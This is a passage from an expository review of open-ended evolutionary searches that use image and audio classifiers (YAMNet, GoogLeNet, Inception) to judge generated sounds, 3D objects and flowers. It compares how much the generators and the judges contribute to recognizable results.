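Many of the champions stopped being convincing when the researchers played the same genome at a different length, although a violin should sound like a violin whether the note lasts one second or five. In further runs, they gave each class five niches, for sounds of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. After a thousand generations, each length had more than 360 different champions, but only around 120 genomes held niches at two lengths and only a handful at three. The number of genomes holding niches at several lengths fell as the search went on.

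Lehman and colleagues required an object to score well from all six sides, whereas the sound engine allowed a different winner at each length. Separate niches encourage variety, and they suit sounds that naturally have one length, such as a single bark. But they also let a sound win a niche with a pattern that YAMNet scores highly only at exactly half a second. At least for instruments, multiplying the confidences for several lengths would be a simple way to require a sound to score well at all of them.

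Jónsson and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring sounds aren't the most realistic examples of their class, especially outside musical instruments, and attribute this to networks being easy to fool. They don't consider this a serious failure, because they want to give composers unfamiliar material. They have put the sounds in an online explorer and used them in largely automated compositions. But nobody has tested how many of the sounds listeners can identify without knowing the label.

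### Doing without the sound classes

*Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier sound searches as limited by pre-trained models. The Oslo group's next large experiment, *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, removes the classifier. The program measures 96 features of each four-second sound and condenses them to two numbers, which place the sound on a grid of 100 by 100 niches. In some runs, it periodically recalculates this mapping from the sounds it has found, which brings it closer to the long-term plan for an engine that forms its own categories.

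Each niche keeps the sound that scores highest on a separate measure, which in the basic version is similarity to one recorded note. The researchers compared maps made automatically with a map based on two acoustic features they had selected from a larger set. The selected features led to the highest average score, 0.66, but the sounds were noisy and much less varied. The average difference between them was 0.15, compared with 0.51 for the best automatic method with the same recorded note. An autoencoder produced less variety than that method, about 0.3, but its sounds were easier to listen to.

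Here too, the sounds with the highest scores weren't the ones the researchers preferred. They judged for themselves how noisy the sounds were and how easy they were to listen to, and they say that tests with human listeners would strengthen the results. Without classes, listeners couldn't be asked to match the sounds to known categories. They could only say whether two sounds seem different, or whether either is worth keeping.

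### What the encoding adds and what the judge adds

| | 3D objects | Flowers | Sounds with YAMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CPPN for material and colour | petal generators with 52 or 13 genes | CPPN and audio graph |
| Judge | GoogLeNet, six views | Inception V3, four kinds of flower | YAMNet, mostly half-second sounds |
| Niches | 1,000 categories | 5,000 regions of genome space | 521 sound classes |
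| Made per main run | 2.5 million | 50,000 or 25,000 | 300,000 |
| Human check | 23 people ranked pictures | the author's own selection | informal listening by the researchers |

The 3D flowers depend most on their encoding. Almost any genome gives them petals and a green stalk, so people see a flower mainly because of how the generator was written. The classifier deserves credit only if people can also tell which kind of flower it is. The 2D generator's pictures need not look like flowers, so they depend more on the classifier.

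A CPPN for solid objects produces smooth shapes and symmetry, which account for most of a goblet's appearance but very little of a Dalmatian's. The other features have to come from selection by the classifier, and the six views prevent an object from scoring well if it resembles the target from only one side. The sound engine's synthesizer waveforms and effects are better suited to instruments than to barking dogs or traffic, which may be why the researchers found the instruments more realistic, even though YAMNet scored both kinds of sound.

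When a champion isn't recognizable, its score hints at which part failed. A low score, as with flamenco, suggests that the encoding couldn't produce a match or that the search didn't find one. A high score for an unrealistic sound means that the judge wrongly accepted it. When a champion is recognizable, the score doesn't show how much the generator and the judge each contributed. Researchers could test this by mixing champions with the output of random genomes from the same generator and asking people to name both. If people called random 3D flowers roses as often as they called champion roses roses, the judge would have added nothing.
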